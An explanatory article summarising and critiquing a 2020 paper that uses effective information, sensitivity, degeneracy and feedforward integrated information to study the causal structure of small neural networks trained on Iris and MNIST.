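# "Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory" (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020)

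## What is the paper, and what did it set out to explain?

*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020) is a paper by Scythia Marrow, Eric J. Michaud and Erik Hoel about the inner workings of artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern machine learning. The authors propose a way to measure how strongly each layer of a network affects the next, and they track this as small networks learn to classify flowers and handwritten digits. Their main measure, effective information (EI), comes from research on consciousness and complex systems. They hoped it would help explain why networks do well on data they were never trained on.

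The preprint appeared on 26 October 2020. The journal *Entropy* published the article on 18 December and marked it as an Editor's Choice. Other works often cite the preprint as "Mattsson et al., 2020". Marrow and Hoel were at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, and Michaud was in the mathematics department at the University of California, Berkeley. Marrow and Michaud share first authorship. All three conceived the ideas and wrote the text. Marrow and Michaud wrote the code, which is public, and Michaud ran the analyses and made the figures. The US Army Research Office and the Allen Discovery Center program funded the work.

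### Networks, training and a puzzle

A feedforward neural network passes numbers in one direction through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of neurons, and a neuron is a place that holds one number, called its activation. Every connection between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next has a number called a weight. To compute a neuron's activation, the program multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum.

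Marrow and colleagues use three such curves. The sigmoid squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a neuron has incoming activations of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1, its sum is 1.5, so its activation is about 0.82 with a sigmoid, 0.91 with tanh and 1.5 with ReLU. The smallest network in the paper has 60 weights. It takes four measurements of an iris flower, passes them through two layers of five neurons each, and ends in three output neurons, one per species.

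Training is the search for good weights. The program starts with random weights, runs labelled examples through the network, and computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Researchers keep some examples out of training for testing. A network generalizes to the extent that it does well on examples it has not seen. It overfits when the training loss keeps falling while performance on the test examples stalls or gets worse.

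Neural networks with enough weights to memorize a large set of images often generalize well, even without an explicit penalty for complexity ("regularization"). This is puzzling because classical theory gives a reason to expect a lot of overfitting. Such a network could reach a training loss near zero by storing the answers, and nothing in the loss would push it towards a rule that works on new images. Marrow and colleagues start from this puzzle, but the networks they train are much smaller than the ones that raise it. The larger of their two main designs has 216 weights.

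### Bits, and the difference between observing and setting

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel use tools from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes, each with probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits, as Tononi (2004) notes when introducing the same idea in *An information integration theory of consciousness*.

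Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable tells you on average about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a machine reports the result. The report carries 1 bit of information about the coin if the machine is always right, about 0.53 bits if it is right nine times in ten, and 0 bits if it reports at random.

If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the perfect machine still makes no mistakes, but the mutual information falls to about 0.47 bits because there is less uncertainty for the machine's report to remove. Mutual information therefore depends on both how the machine works and how often each input comes up, and much of the paper's argument relies on this.

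Mutual information also does not distinguish causation from correlation. If one switch controls two lamps and someone flips it at random, seeing one lamp tells you whether the other is on. The lamps share 1 bit of mutual information, although neither affects the other. You can test this by disconnecting one lamp from the switch and turning it on and off with its own battery. The other lamp stays as the switch left it, and the mutual information drops to zero. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this kind of intervention is do(x), which means setting a variable to the value x rather than observing that it has that value.

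The same thing can happen in a network. Two neurons in one layer may both become active for the same pen stroke in a handwritten digit. A neuron in the next layer that depends on only one of them will then correlate with both. Randomizing the two neurons independently removes the spurious correlation, for the same reason that a randomized trial does in medicine.

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between a layer's joint input and joint output when the experimenter sets each input neuron independently to a value drawn uniformly from its range. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel call this way of setting the inputs a maximum-entropy perturbation. Because the experimenter sets the inputs at random, any information the output carries about them comes through the layer's connections.

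### The information bottleneck

Other researchers had applied information theory to the generalization puzzle before Marrow and colleagues. The best-known earlier attempt is the information bottleneck, proposed by Naftali Tishby and collaborators. It holds that a good layer keeps the information in the input that helps predict the correct label and discards the rest. If X is the input, Y the label and T a layer's activations, the ideal layer minimizes I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where I is mutual information and β sets how heavily prediction counts relative to compression.

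Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted each layer by these two quantities, on what they call the information plane, and tracked how the layers moved during training. Their main task had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 equally likely input patterns, and a yes-or-no label. To calculate the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins. They repeated the calculation for 50 random starting points.

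They found that the layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase, during which the training error stayed low. They wrote that they believe this compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". If they are right, networks avoid overfitting because training itself makes them discard the details they would need for memorizing.

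Marrow and colleagues call the approach promising but raise three objections. The practical one is that mutual information is hard to estimate in larger networks. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) makes the same point, and adds that the difficulty can seriously affect the validity of the information plane on large real-world data sets. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had left such problems outside the scope of their work. It is not clear that EI is any easier to calculate, since Marrow and colleagues had to shrink their digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 to reduce the computation it required.

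They also cite 2019 work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, which found that the theory's predictions fail for certain activation functions and network shapes. These failures are a more serious problem for the theory, but they don't by themselves support replacing it with EI.

The objection they call more fundamental is that the information bottleneck's measurements depend on the data. If the same trained network is given a different mix of inputs, every layer moves on the information plane, just as the perfect machine's score changed when the coin changed. The objection is weakest for Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own toy task, where all 4,096 input settings are equally likely, so the data already amount to a maximum-entropy perturbation of the first layer. It is stronger for natural images and for deeper layers, whose inputs are whatever the earlier layers produce.

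### The argument for studying causes

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel base their own proposal on this objection. Generalization, they argue, is by definition performance across different data sets, including ones nobody has collected yet, so a quantity that changes with the data set cannot fully explain it. A full explanation also has to consider what stays the same. In a trained network, this is the set of causal relationships between neurons, which depend only on the connections, weights and activation functions. They call the full set of these relationships between one layer's neurons and the next layer's the causal structure. They hypothesize that networks generalize because the causal structures of their layers become different from one another during training, in ways that fit the task.

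Marrow, Michaud and Hoel extend the preprint's argument slightly in the journal version. They add that generalization covers data from outside the training distribution as well as within it, and that a maximum-entropy perturbation reflects how a network handles unfamiliar data because it is "an unbiased sampling of the state-space".

Part of this argument is hard to dispute. Once training stops, the weights fix the network's output for every possible input, so its performance on any future data set does depend on its causal structure. But it also depends on the data set. If the labels "3" and "4" are swapped in the test set of a network that recognizes digits well, its accuracy on those two digits collapses, while its weights, causal structure and EI stay the same. Good generalization depends on how well a network matches a task, and a measurement that leaves out the task captures only part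 of that. The argument therefore supports studying causal structure as one ingredient of generalization, but does not show that causal structure is enough to explain it.

The word "unbiased" could also mislead, because EI is still mutual information under one particular distribution of inputs, the uniform one. Using this distribution by convention has the advantage of making layers comparable across data sets, but it doesn't make the distribution representative of the inputs a network will receive in use. Almost every image made of uniform random pixels looks like static, and good performance on static is not what people usually mean by generalization. The case for *setting* the inputs instead of observing them seems stronger than the case for setting them uniformly, since separating causes from correlations requires intervention whatever distribution one picks.

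### Where effective information came from

Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced EI in a 2003 paper, *Measuring information integration*, as a step towards measuring consciousness. Tononi restated the method in 2004. He divides a group of neural elements into two parts, A and B, replaces A's outputs with independent noise, and measures the mutual information between that noise and B's response. The result is high when the connections from A to B are strong and specialized, so that different patterns in A produce different patterns in B. It is low when A has little effect on B, or the same effect whatever A does. Tononi then looks for the division across which the two parts affect each other least, relative to their capacity. The EI across that division, counted in both directions, is Φ, or integrated information, which he identifies with the quantity of consciousness.

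Hoel came to EI through this research. He did his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with Tononi on the committee. His dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), includes a 2013 paper with Larissa Albantakis and Tononi that used EI differently, applying it to whole systems such as Boolean networks of logic gates. They set a system to each of its possible states with equal probability and measured how much its next state revealed about the one before.

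Hoel (2016) illustrates EI with four-state systems in *When the map is better than the territory*. If each state leads to a different successor, EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If every state leads to all four with equal probability, EI is 0. Information can be lost through noise or through overlap, where several states lead reliably to the same successor, so you can't tell from the successor which state preceded it. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi called freedom from noise "determinism" and this overlap "degeneracy". EI also grows with the number of distinguishable states. A light switch that controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit, and a dial with 256 positions that controls 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits.

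The 2013 paper's main claim was that a coarser description of a system can have higher EI than a detailed one, a phenomenon called causal emergence. In one example, six logic gates have an EI of 2.43 bits when described gate by gate and 3 bits when grouped into larger units. Marrow and colleagues do not use this claim, but they do adopt the 2013 paper's practice of splitting EI into components.

Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, then extended EI to graphs, which are collections of nodes joined by links. They replaced the intervention with an imaginary walker that starts at a random node and follows the links according to their weights. EI reaches its maximum of log₂ N bits in a one-way ring of N nodes, where each node leads only to the next, and is zero if all the nodes lead to the same node. Klein and Hoel cautioned that EI is informative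 about causation when the links represent real interactions, but only describes the shape of the graph when they represent correlations.

The neural-network version is in some ways closer to the 2003 original than to either of these successors. One layer replaces A and the next replaces B, noise goes into the first layer, and only one direction matters because a feedforward network has no backward connections. Marrow and colleagues kept degeneracy from the later work. They dropped determinism, because neurons in a standard network add no noise of their own, and replaced it with a new component, sensitivity, which measures how much each connection transmits by itself.

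## How does the paper measure a layer's causal structure?

All of the paper's measures start from random values in a layer's input neurons. They differ in how many inputs vary at once and in whether the outputs are measured together or one at a time.

### From random values to bits

For n input neurons connected to m output neurons, Marrow and colleagues estimate EI in five steps:

1. Cut each neuron's range into B equal bins.
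2. Draw a value for every input neuron, independently and uniformly from its range.
3. Pass these values through the weights and the activation function, and record the m outputs.
4. Replace every value with the number of its bin, and add one to the count for that combination of input bins and output bins.
5. Repeat with many samples, turn the counts into probabilities, and compute the mutual information.

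Suppose two inputs feed one sigmoid neuron with weights of 2 and −1, and each neuron's activation range is divided into 8 bins of width 0.125. Sampled inputs of 0.30 and 0.90 give a weighted sum of −0.30 and an output of about 0.43. The inputs fall in the third and eighth bins and the output in the fourth, so the count for that combination goes up by one.

In the paper's notation, with L₁ for the input neurons and L₂ for the output neurons, the result is

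EI = I(L₁; L₂) | do(L₁ = Hᵐᵃˣ) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where x is a combination of input bins, y is a combination of output bins, and Hᵐᵃˣ stands for the maximum-entropy perturbation.

The main practical difficulty is the number of combinations. A layer has Bⁿ possible input combinations and Bᵐ possible output combinations, so five neurons on each side and 8 bins give about a billion possible pairs. Marrow and colleagues used 10 million samples per measurement. In their tests with 8 bins, EI had levelled off by 10 million samples for layers up to six neurons wide, but it is unclear whether that many samples are enough for the digit network's 25-neuron input layer.

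Marrow, Michaud and Hoel released their method as deep-ei, a package for networks built with the PyTorch library. Its functions use 64 bins by default. The paper's experiments used versions before 0.7.0, so the code that produced the published figures may differ in detail from what the current documentation shows.

### What a single connection carries

The simplest layer has one input, one output and one weight. Marrow and colleagues plot its EI against the weight for each activation function, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. Every curve rises from near zero to a peak and then declines. The peak is at a weight of e (about 2.72) for sigmoid, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU. They conclude that the most important weights in a network may be those that carry the most information rather than the largest.

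The sigmoid curve can be checked by calculating EI with 8 bins. At a weight of 1, the output ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, which covers two bins, and EI is about 0.95 bits. At a weight of e, the output reaches 0.94 and EI is about 1.64 bits. At a weight of 20, the sigmoid saturates, meaning it flattens near the end of its range. Nearly every input then puts the output in the top bin, so the output carries little information about the input and EI is only about 0.36 bits.

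The paper gives the peak weights without a derivation, and those for sigmoid and tanh appear to be approximations. Under the paper's definition, as the bins become very fine, the sigmoid peak is at about 2.70 and the tanh peak at about 1.27. The curves are nearly flat there, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

With a ReLU activation, if the input and output have the same range and 8 bins each, a weight of 1 maps every input bin to its own output bin, so EI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A weight of 0.5 maps the 8 input bins to the lower 4 output bins, two to each. The output then shows which pair of bins the input came from but not which bin in the pair, so EI is 2 bits.

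For ReLU, EI declines beyond the peak because the experimenter limits the output range. Marrow and colleagues attribute the decline to saturation for all three functions, but ReLU has no maximum output. A weight of 2 doubles every positive input, so halving the output recovers the input exactly. In deep-ei's source code, ReLU neurons have a range of 0 to 10, and the EI calculation leaves out any sample with an output above 10. At a weight of 2, this leaves only inputs up to 5, which fill four input bins, so EI is 2 bits. At a weight of 4, EI is 1 bit. A wider output range with bins of the same width would restore all 3 bits in both cases.

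Other work draws the same distinction between activation functions. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) compares two-layer networks with random weights. Large weights lose information when the activation function flattens at both ends, but with ReLU the mutual information keeps rising as the weights grow. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe and colleagues, 2019) found that simple binning makes networks with tanh-like activation functions appear to compress their inputs as the neurons saturate. EI also uses simple binning, so a fall in a sigmoid layer's EI may mean only that its weights have grown large.

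The package can instead fit the output range to the values that occur, but its documentation advises "great caution" with this option. Sensitivity and EI use different inputs, so a fitted range could give them different bins, and subtracting one from the other would no longer make sense.

### Adding up the connections

Most neurons have several inputs, which can reinforce or mask one another. The paper therefore compares EI with two sums over single connections. The first is sensitivity:

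Sensitivity = Σ I(tᵢ; tⱼ) | do(i = Hᵐᵃˣ),

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the activations of input neuron i and output neuron j, and the sum covers every pair. Only neuron i varies, while all the other inputs stay at 0. The formula itself doesn't mention the 0, but the paper's appendix and the code's documentation both specify it.

Degeneracy is what remains after subtracting EI:

Degeneracy = sensitivity − EI.

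Marrow and colleagues interpret degeneracy as the information lost because connections overlap. Sensitivity and degeneracy are the two axes of the causal plane. A layer has zero effective information (EI) if the two are equal.

The second sum looks almost the same:

EI_parts = Σ I(tᵢ; tⱼ) | do(L₁ = Hᵐᵃˣ).

EI_parts treats each pair of input i and output neuron j separately, while all the inputs vary at random. The inputs other than i therefore act as noise in neuron j's response to i. EI_parts measures how much information a connection carries while the other inputs are active, whereas sensitivity measures how much it could carry if they were inactive.

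Feedforward integrated information is the difference between the whole and these parts:

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts.

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel needed a new measure because the usual form of integrated information is zero for any network without feedback. Calculating it also involves searching through every way of dividing the system, which is practical only for very small systems. Calculating EI_parts takes only nm small histograms of B² cells each. To decide how many samples to use, they keep doubling the number until they expect another doubling to change EI_parts by less than 5%. For larger layers, they measure EI_parts at 100,000 to 2 million samples, fit the curve A/s^α + C, where s is the number of samples, and use the curve's value at s = 10¹⁵.

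### An OR gate

A two-input OR gate illustrates how the measures are related. Its output is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. In this example, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and these two values are the bins.

Sensitivity adds up the information the output carries about each input while the other input is held at 0. With the second input at 0, the output equals the first input and carries 1 bit about it. The same is true with the inputs exchanged, so sensitivity is 2 bits.

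When both inputs vary, the output is 1 three times in four. Because the inputs fully determine the output, EI equals the output's entropy, about 0.81 bits. Degeneracy is therefore 1.19 bits. The paper's interpretation fits this case, since two bits go in and only 0.81 come out. *On the Information Engine of Circuit Design* lists the same figures for this gate, including the 1.19-bit difference.

EI_parts adds up what each input reveals about the output while the other varies. If the first input is 1, the output must be 1. If it is 0, the output depends on the second input and has one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each input carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. EI_parts is therefore 0.62 bits, and feedforward integrated information is +0.19 bits. The two inputs together give slightly more information about the output than the sum of their separate contributions.

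An AND gate is an OR gate with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged everywhere. EI, EI_parts and feedforward integrated information are the same for both gates, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) also gives 0.8113 bits for the AND gate's total. But sensitivity changes with the labels. It drops from 2 bits to 0, because an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Degeneracy becomes −0.81 bits, which makes no sense as an amount of lost information.

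This can also happen in the kind of layer the paper studies. One example is a sigmoid neuron with two inputs, weights of 20 and −20, and 8 bins per neuron. Each connection carries about 0.36 bits when the other input is held at zero, so sensitivity is about 0.7 bits. When both inputs vary, their effects partly cancel, which keeps the neuron out of saturation more often. EI is then about 1.4 bits, so degeneracy is again negative. Holding the other inputs at zero is convenient, but that choice affects the measured sensitivity.

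### One input, two copies

Now suppose one fair binary input feeds two outputs that each copy it. The outputs together determine the input exactly, so EI is 1 bit. Each of the two connections also carries 1 bit, so sensitivity and EI_parts are both 2 bits. Degeneracy is therefore 1 bit, and feedforward integrated information is −1 bit.

| Example | EI | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | EI_parts | Feedforward integrated information |
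|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0.81 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.62 | +0.19 |
| AND gate | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.62 | +0.19 |
| One input copied to two outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| XOR gate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

*All values are in bits. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.*

The copying layer loses no information and has no noise. Yet by the paper's interpretation, its degeneracy of 1 bit means overlapping connections have destroyed information, and its negative feedforward integrated information means its joint effects are mostly noise. Degeneracy is positive and feedforward integrated information is negative here only because the two sums count the same bit twice, while EI counts it once.

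The copying layer also contradicts Marrow and colleagues' statement that EI and EI_parts are identical when each neuron receives only one connection. Each output here receives exactly one connection, but the two measures differ by one bit. The statement becomes true if each input also feeds only one output. Layers in the paper's networks are far from that condition, since every input neuron connects to every output neuron.

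A layer's position on the causal plane doesn't determine whether it loses information. The XOR gate has the same sensitivity and degeneracy as the copying layer, so both sit at the same point on the plane, but the XOR gate discards one of its two input bits while the copying layer keeps all of its input. This example tests the measures rather than modeling the paper's networks, because no single neuron of the kind the paper uses can compute XOR.

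### What a negative value means

Research on "synergy", the information that several variables provide only in combination, offers a better interpretation of the negative values. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, examined the same subtraction for several inputs and one output. They describe the result as synergy minus redundancy, where redundancy is information that more than one input provides. For the AND gate they get about 0.189 bits, which matches the +0.19 above, and they show that the gate's synergy must be larger than that. They also construct a case where the subtraction gives zero even though there is one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy.

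Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) make a similar point about a related measure in *Measuring Integrated Information*. They say a negative value is awkward if the measure represents integration, but makes sense as a sign of overall redundancy. Marrow and colleagues cite this work but interpret the negative sign as noise.

Griffith and Koch show that the subtraction equals the dependence among the inputs once the output is known, minus their dependence beforehand. A maximum-entropy perturbation makes the inputs independent, so the second term is zero, and the first can't be negative. So redundancy can make feedforward integrated information negative only in a layer with more than one output, provided there are enough samples and no outputs fall outside the range.

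For several outputs, the measure splits into two parts:

φ_feedforward = (joint effects on each output, added up) − (repetition among the outputs).

The first part is the sum of these single-output values, so it is zero or more. The second is the information each output carries about the whole input layer, summed over the outputs, minus EI. The OR gate has 0.19 bits of joint effects and no repetition. The copying layer has no joint effects and 1 bit of repetition. A negative value means that repetition among the outputs exceeds the inputs' joint effects. It doesn't mean that the joint effects are noisy. A positive value could rise during training just because the outputs have become less alike.

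### Ceilings and the number of bins

The size of a layer limits each measure before training begins. A neuron with B bins can carry at most log₂ B bits, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either side. Tononi pointed out the same limit for the original version of EI. For n inputs and m outputs,

EI ≤ min(n, m) log₂ B,  and  sensitivity ≤ nm log₂ B.

The limit on EI grows with the number of neurons on the layer's narrower side, and the limit on sensitivity grows with the number of connections. With 8 bins, the digit network's first layer, from 25 neurons to 6, can have an EI of at most 18 bits but a sensitivity of up to 450 bits. The iris network's last layer, from 5 neurons to 3, has limits of 9 and 45 bits. Sigmoid layers without biases have a lower sensitivity limit because, when all the other inputs are 0, a connection can move the output only above 0.5 or only below it,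 and so reaches half the bins. This lowers the sensitivity limit of the digit network's first layer to 300 bits.

In a large layer, degeneracy must therefore offset most of the sensitivity. If the digit network's first layer had a sensitivity of 200 bits, its degeneracy would be at least 182 bits, whatever the network had learned. This makes raw distances on the causal plane hard to compare between layers of different sizes.

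EI_parts has a tighter upper limit than sensitivity. Because the inputs are independent, the amounts of information they separately carry about an output can't add up to more than that output's entropy, which is at most log₂ B bits. For m outputs, EI_parts is therefore at most m log₂ B, or 18 bits for the first digit layer.

EI also depends on the number of bins. For a ReLU connection with a weight of 1, it is 3 bits with 8 bins, 4 bits with 16 and 6 bits with 64. Marrow and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bins sets the height of these curves. But they write that a layer's EI converges with enough samples and bins, and that this contradicts the view that mutual information in a deterministic system is always infinite. In the preprint, they had written only that EI values "tend to converge". The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the ReLU example, where EI is finite for any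 fixed number of bins but grows without limit as the bins get finer.

The paper's main evidence for convergence across different numbers of bins comes from EI_parts, in a layer with 30 input and 30 output neurons. EI_parts can level off because the other 29 inputs add noise to each connection, which finer bins can't remove. EI takes all the inputs into account, so it doesn't have this noise. Feedforward integrated information, which is EI minus EI_parts, can therefore rise with enough bins just because EI keeps growing after EI_parts has leveled off. The size of feedforward integrated information, and in some layers its sign, depends on the number of bins as well as on the network.

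## What did the experiments find, and how strong is the evidence?

Marrow and colleagues trained small networks on two standard data sets, Iris and MNIST, and calculated their measures repeatedly during training. Iris covers 150 flowers, and MNIST is a large collection of handwritten digits. They kept only the digits 0 to 4 and shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels, so a network for this task has 25 inputs and 5 outputs.

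The Iris networks have layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. For MNIST, the text gives 25, 6, 6 and 5 (216 weights), while the figures give 25, 6, 6, 6 and 5 (252 weights). The longer version is probably right, because the text also mentions four densely connected layers, which requires a third hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The longer version also appears in *Examining the causal structures of artificial neural networks using information theory*, the EI research group's page of videos accompanying the paper.

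The main networks used sigmoid neurons without biases, the constants that many networks add to each weighted sum. Marrow and colleagues trained them by gradient descent with a learning rate (the factor that scales each weight update) of 0.01. The loss was the mean squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. Training ran for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training examples) on Iris, with 10 examples per update, and for 500 epochs on MNIST, with 50 examples per update. They trained each design three times, from different random starting weights.

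Marrow and colleagues give no accuracy figures for any network, and they don't say how many bins they used for these runs. Their sampling tests for EI used 8 bins, so the calculations below also use 8.

### Effective information and the loss

The first finding is that EI changes most while the loss is falling fastest. Marrow and colleagues write that the two "significantly match", but they judged this by eye, from three runs per task, and report no statistical test. They repeated the measurement with tanh and ReLU neurons and found broadly similar changes in EI. The plots for these neurons cover only EI on MNIST, so they don't show whether the paper's other findings also hold.

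The match itself seems believable, but it would be surprising if it failed. EI depends only on the weights, and gradient descent moves the weights fastest when the loss is falling fastest. If g is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to all the weights) and η is the learning rate, a small update moves the weights by a distance of η|g| and lowers the loss by about η|g|². Combining the two gives

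distance moved ≈ √(η × fall in loss).

With a learning rate of 0.01, an update that lowers the loss by 0.0001 moves the weights by about 0.001, while one that lowers it by 0.000001 moves them by about 0.0001. The relation is only approximate when each update uses a small batch of examples, but larger drops in loss still tend to come with larger weight changes. Almost any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, such as their average size, would therefore change most during the steep part of the loss curve. Marrow and colleagues don't compare EI with a simple quantity like this. Without that comparison, the match shows that EI responds to training, but not that it responds to anything more specific than the weights moving.

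### What happens during overfitting

Marrow and colleagues also report that EI was "generally flat across all layers" once the networks began to overfit. They take this to mean that the information in the causal structure stopped changing after the networks had fitted their task. The training loss is nearly level by then, so slow weight movement would again keep EI flat.

The MNIST networks may also be unable to overfit much. MNIST has roughly 30,000 training images of the digits 0 to 4, and a network with about 250 weights can memorize only a small fraction of them. Any gap between training and test performance is therefore probably small.

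On their video page, the EI research group describe this period a little differently. They report that the hidden layers drift towards degeneracy just as overfitting begins, along with other changes in behavior. This drift lowers EI, so "generally flat" may hide a small but systematic decline.

The documentation for torch-foresight (Michaud, 2019), an earlier package for studying how networks train, shows a third pattern. In an example under *Effective Information*, the EI of a network with no hidden layers grows quickly while the training and test losses fall, then declines and levels off as the test loss levels off. When the network overfits, EI slowly rises.

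This doesn't contradict the 2020 paper, because the two programs calculate different quantities. The function in torch-foresight's *Source code for foresight.ei* injects no noise and ignores the activation function. By default, it replaces negative weights with 0 and rescales each neuron's outgoing weights to sum to 1. It then subtracts the average entropy of these sets of weights from the entropy of their average, as Klein and Hoel did for graphs.

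Suppose one input neuron has outgoing weights of 3 and 1, and another has weights of 1 and 3. After rescaling, the first pair becomes 0.75 and 0.25, and the second becomes 0.25 and 0.75. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each pair has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so EI is 0.19 bits. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change this value. In the 2020 paper's version of EI, the same multiplication would heavily saturate sigmoid neurons and change EI a lot.

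The torch-foresight example is one curve from one network, so it is weak evidence about overfitting in general. But together with the video page, it makes it less likely that a flat EI is a general sign of overfitting. Whether EI rises, falls or stays level seems to depend on how it is defined and on the layer.

### Movement in the causal plane

Marrow and colleagues next plot each layer's path through the causal plane. On their plot, a layer moves vertically when its sensitivity and degeneracy increase together, and horizontally when its EI changes.

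Marrow, Michaud and Hoel saw sensitivity increase before degeneracy did in many cases, especially in hidden and output layers, but they don't say how many layers or runs followed this order. The pattern fits their expectation that training would reshape causal structure in stages, but the choice of starting weights may explain much of it.

Each starting weight is a random number between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. The limit is 0.5 for a neuron with 4 inputs and 0.2 for one with 25. These weights are far below 2.7, the weight at which a single sigmoid connection carries the most information. With 8 bins, a connection carries no information until its weight passes about 0.51 in size, because a smaller weight can't move the output out of its bin while the other inputs are at 0. Every layer would then start with a sensitivity of zero, and sensitivity could only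 go up. With finer bins, sensitivity would start above zero but could still rise a lot.

Growing weights can also produce the later increase in degeneracy. In a neuron with six inputs, all with weights of 1.5, each connection carries about 1.4 bits when the other inputs are held at 0, so sensitivity is about 8.3 bits. When all six inputs vary, their sum is almost always large enough to put the output in the top bin, and EI is below 0.1 bits. Degeneracy therefore cancels nearly all the sensitivity, even though the neuron is untrained. A useful control would be to scale up an untrained network's random weights step by step and plot how its sensitivity and degeneracy change.

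The comparison between tasks raises a similar problem. Marrow and colleagues find that the MNIST layers move more and end up further apart than the Iris layers, which stay close to the line where EI is zero. They predicted this because MNIST is the more complex task, while the Iris species can mostly be separated by straight boundaries.

The Iris and MNIST networks differ in shape as well as in task, and layers with more connections can reach a higher sensitivity. The Iris network's three layers have 20, 25 and 15 connections, while the MNIST network's four have 150, 36, 36 and 30. The MNIST layers would therefore tend to spread out more on the plots even if both networks had learned equally simple tasks. The vertical axis of the published plots reaches 50 bits for Iris and 250 for MNIST, and layer size alone could explain most of that difference.

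To isolate the effect of task complexity, you would need to train identical networks on tasks of different difficulty. For example, the MNIST network could learn to sort the same images into five groups by something easy, such as overall brightness. If its layers still spread as far, task complexity would not be the cause.

### Adding and removing layers

Marrow and colleagues also varied the depth of the MNIST network, using either one hidden layer of six neurons or five such layers. They report that both versions trained as accurately as the original. In the plots, the shallow network's layers move a lot, while the deep network's layers move very little and stay near the zero-EI line. They conclude that redundant layers add nothing to EI during training.

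In the figure's caption, they go further and write that the causal plane "shows which layers are redundant". The plot doesn't support this claim. According to the same caption, all five hidden layers show minimal movement. If one hidden layer is enough for the task, four of the five are unnecessary, but a plot in which all five behave alike can't show which four. The preprint's caption does not include the claim.

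A layer near the zero-EI line may still contribute to the network's output. In a feedforward network, information about the input has to pass through every layer to reach the output neurons, so if one layer gave the same output for every input, the network would give every image the same answer. A measured EI near zero could instead mean that the bins are too wide. With 8 bins, outputs between 0.50 and 0.62 all fall in the same bin, but the next layer can respond to the differences between them if its weights are large.

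Some layers of a deep sigmoid network may also move so little because they receive a weak training signal, whether or not they are redundant. The signal that determines how each weight changes starts from the loss and travels backwards through the network. Each sigmoid multiplies it by the slope of the curve, which is at most 1/4. The signal for the first set of weights passes through two sigmoids in the shallow network, which multiply it by at most 1/16, and six in the deep one, which multiply it by at most 1/4,096. Small weights weaken it further. Accuracy figures and a record of how much the weights changed would help to separate weak signal from redundancy.

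Marrow, Michaud and Hoel saw the limits of this test. In the notes that accompany deep-ei, they write that networks don't need to be deep to do well on MNIST or Iris. They list as an open question whether hidden layers spread out in the causal plane on harder tasks that require depth.

### Too few samples for 25 inputs

Feedforward integrated information grows larger in the MNIST networks than in the Iris networks. The MNIST plot runs from 0 to 8 bits, and the Iris plot from −1 to 2. Marrow and colleagues suggest that recognizing digits requires more joint effects, while learning Iris is closer to linear.

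The MNIST network's first layer has far more combinations of input bins than 10 million samples can cover, which is a more serious problem for this comparison than the difference in network size.

| Layer | Possible input combinations | Average samples per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, 4 to 5 neurons | 4,096 | 2,441 |
| Iris, 5 to 5 and 5 to 3 | 32,768 | 305 |
| MNIST, 25 to 6 | 3.8 × 10²² | 0.0000000000000003 |
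| MNIST, 6 to 6 and 6 to 5 | 262,144 | 38 |

*With 8 bins per neuron and 10 million samples.*

Even with only 2 bins per neuron, the 25 inputs have 33.5 million combinations, more than three times the number of samples.

The consequences follow from the way deep-ei calculates EI:

EI = H(inputs) + H(outputs) − H(inputs and outputs together).

The program estimates each entropy from the combinations it has counted. In the MNIST network's first layer, the chance that any two of the 10 million samples share an input combination is about one in a billion. Every input combination therefore occurs once, and so does every pairing of inputs with outputs. The input entropy and the joint entropy of inputs and outputs are both log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23.3 bits, so they cancel, and the estimate of EI equals H(outputs), the entropy of the output layer. This would be true even if the outputs were replaced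 with random numbers unrelated to the inputs.

The estimate for this layer is too high, but it still has meaning because the exact inputs determine the outputs. The paper's definition of EI uses binned inputs, and an input's bin doesn't fix its exact value. With 25 inputs known only by their bins, the output could often fall into either of two neighboring bins. The correct EI is H(outputs) minus this remaining uncertainty.

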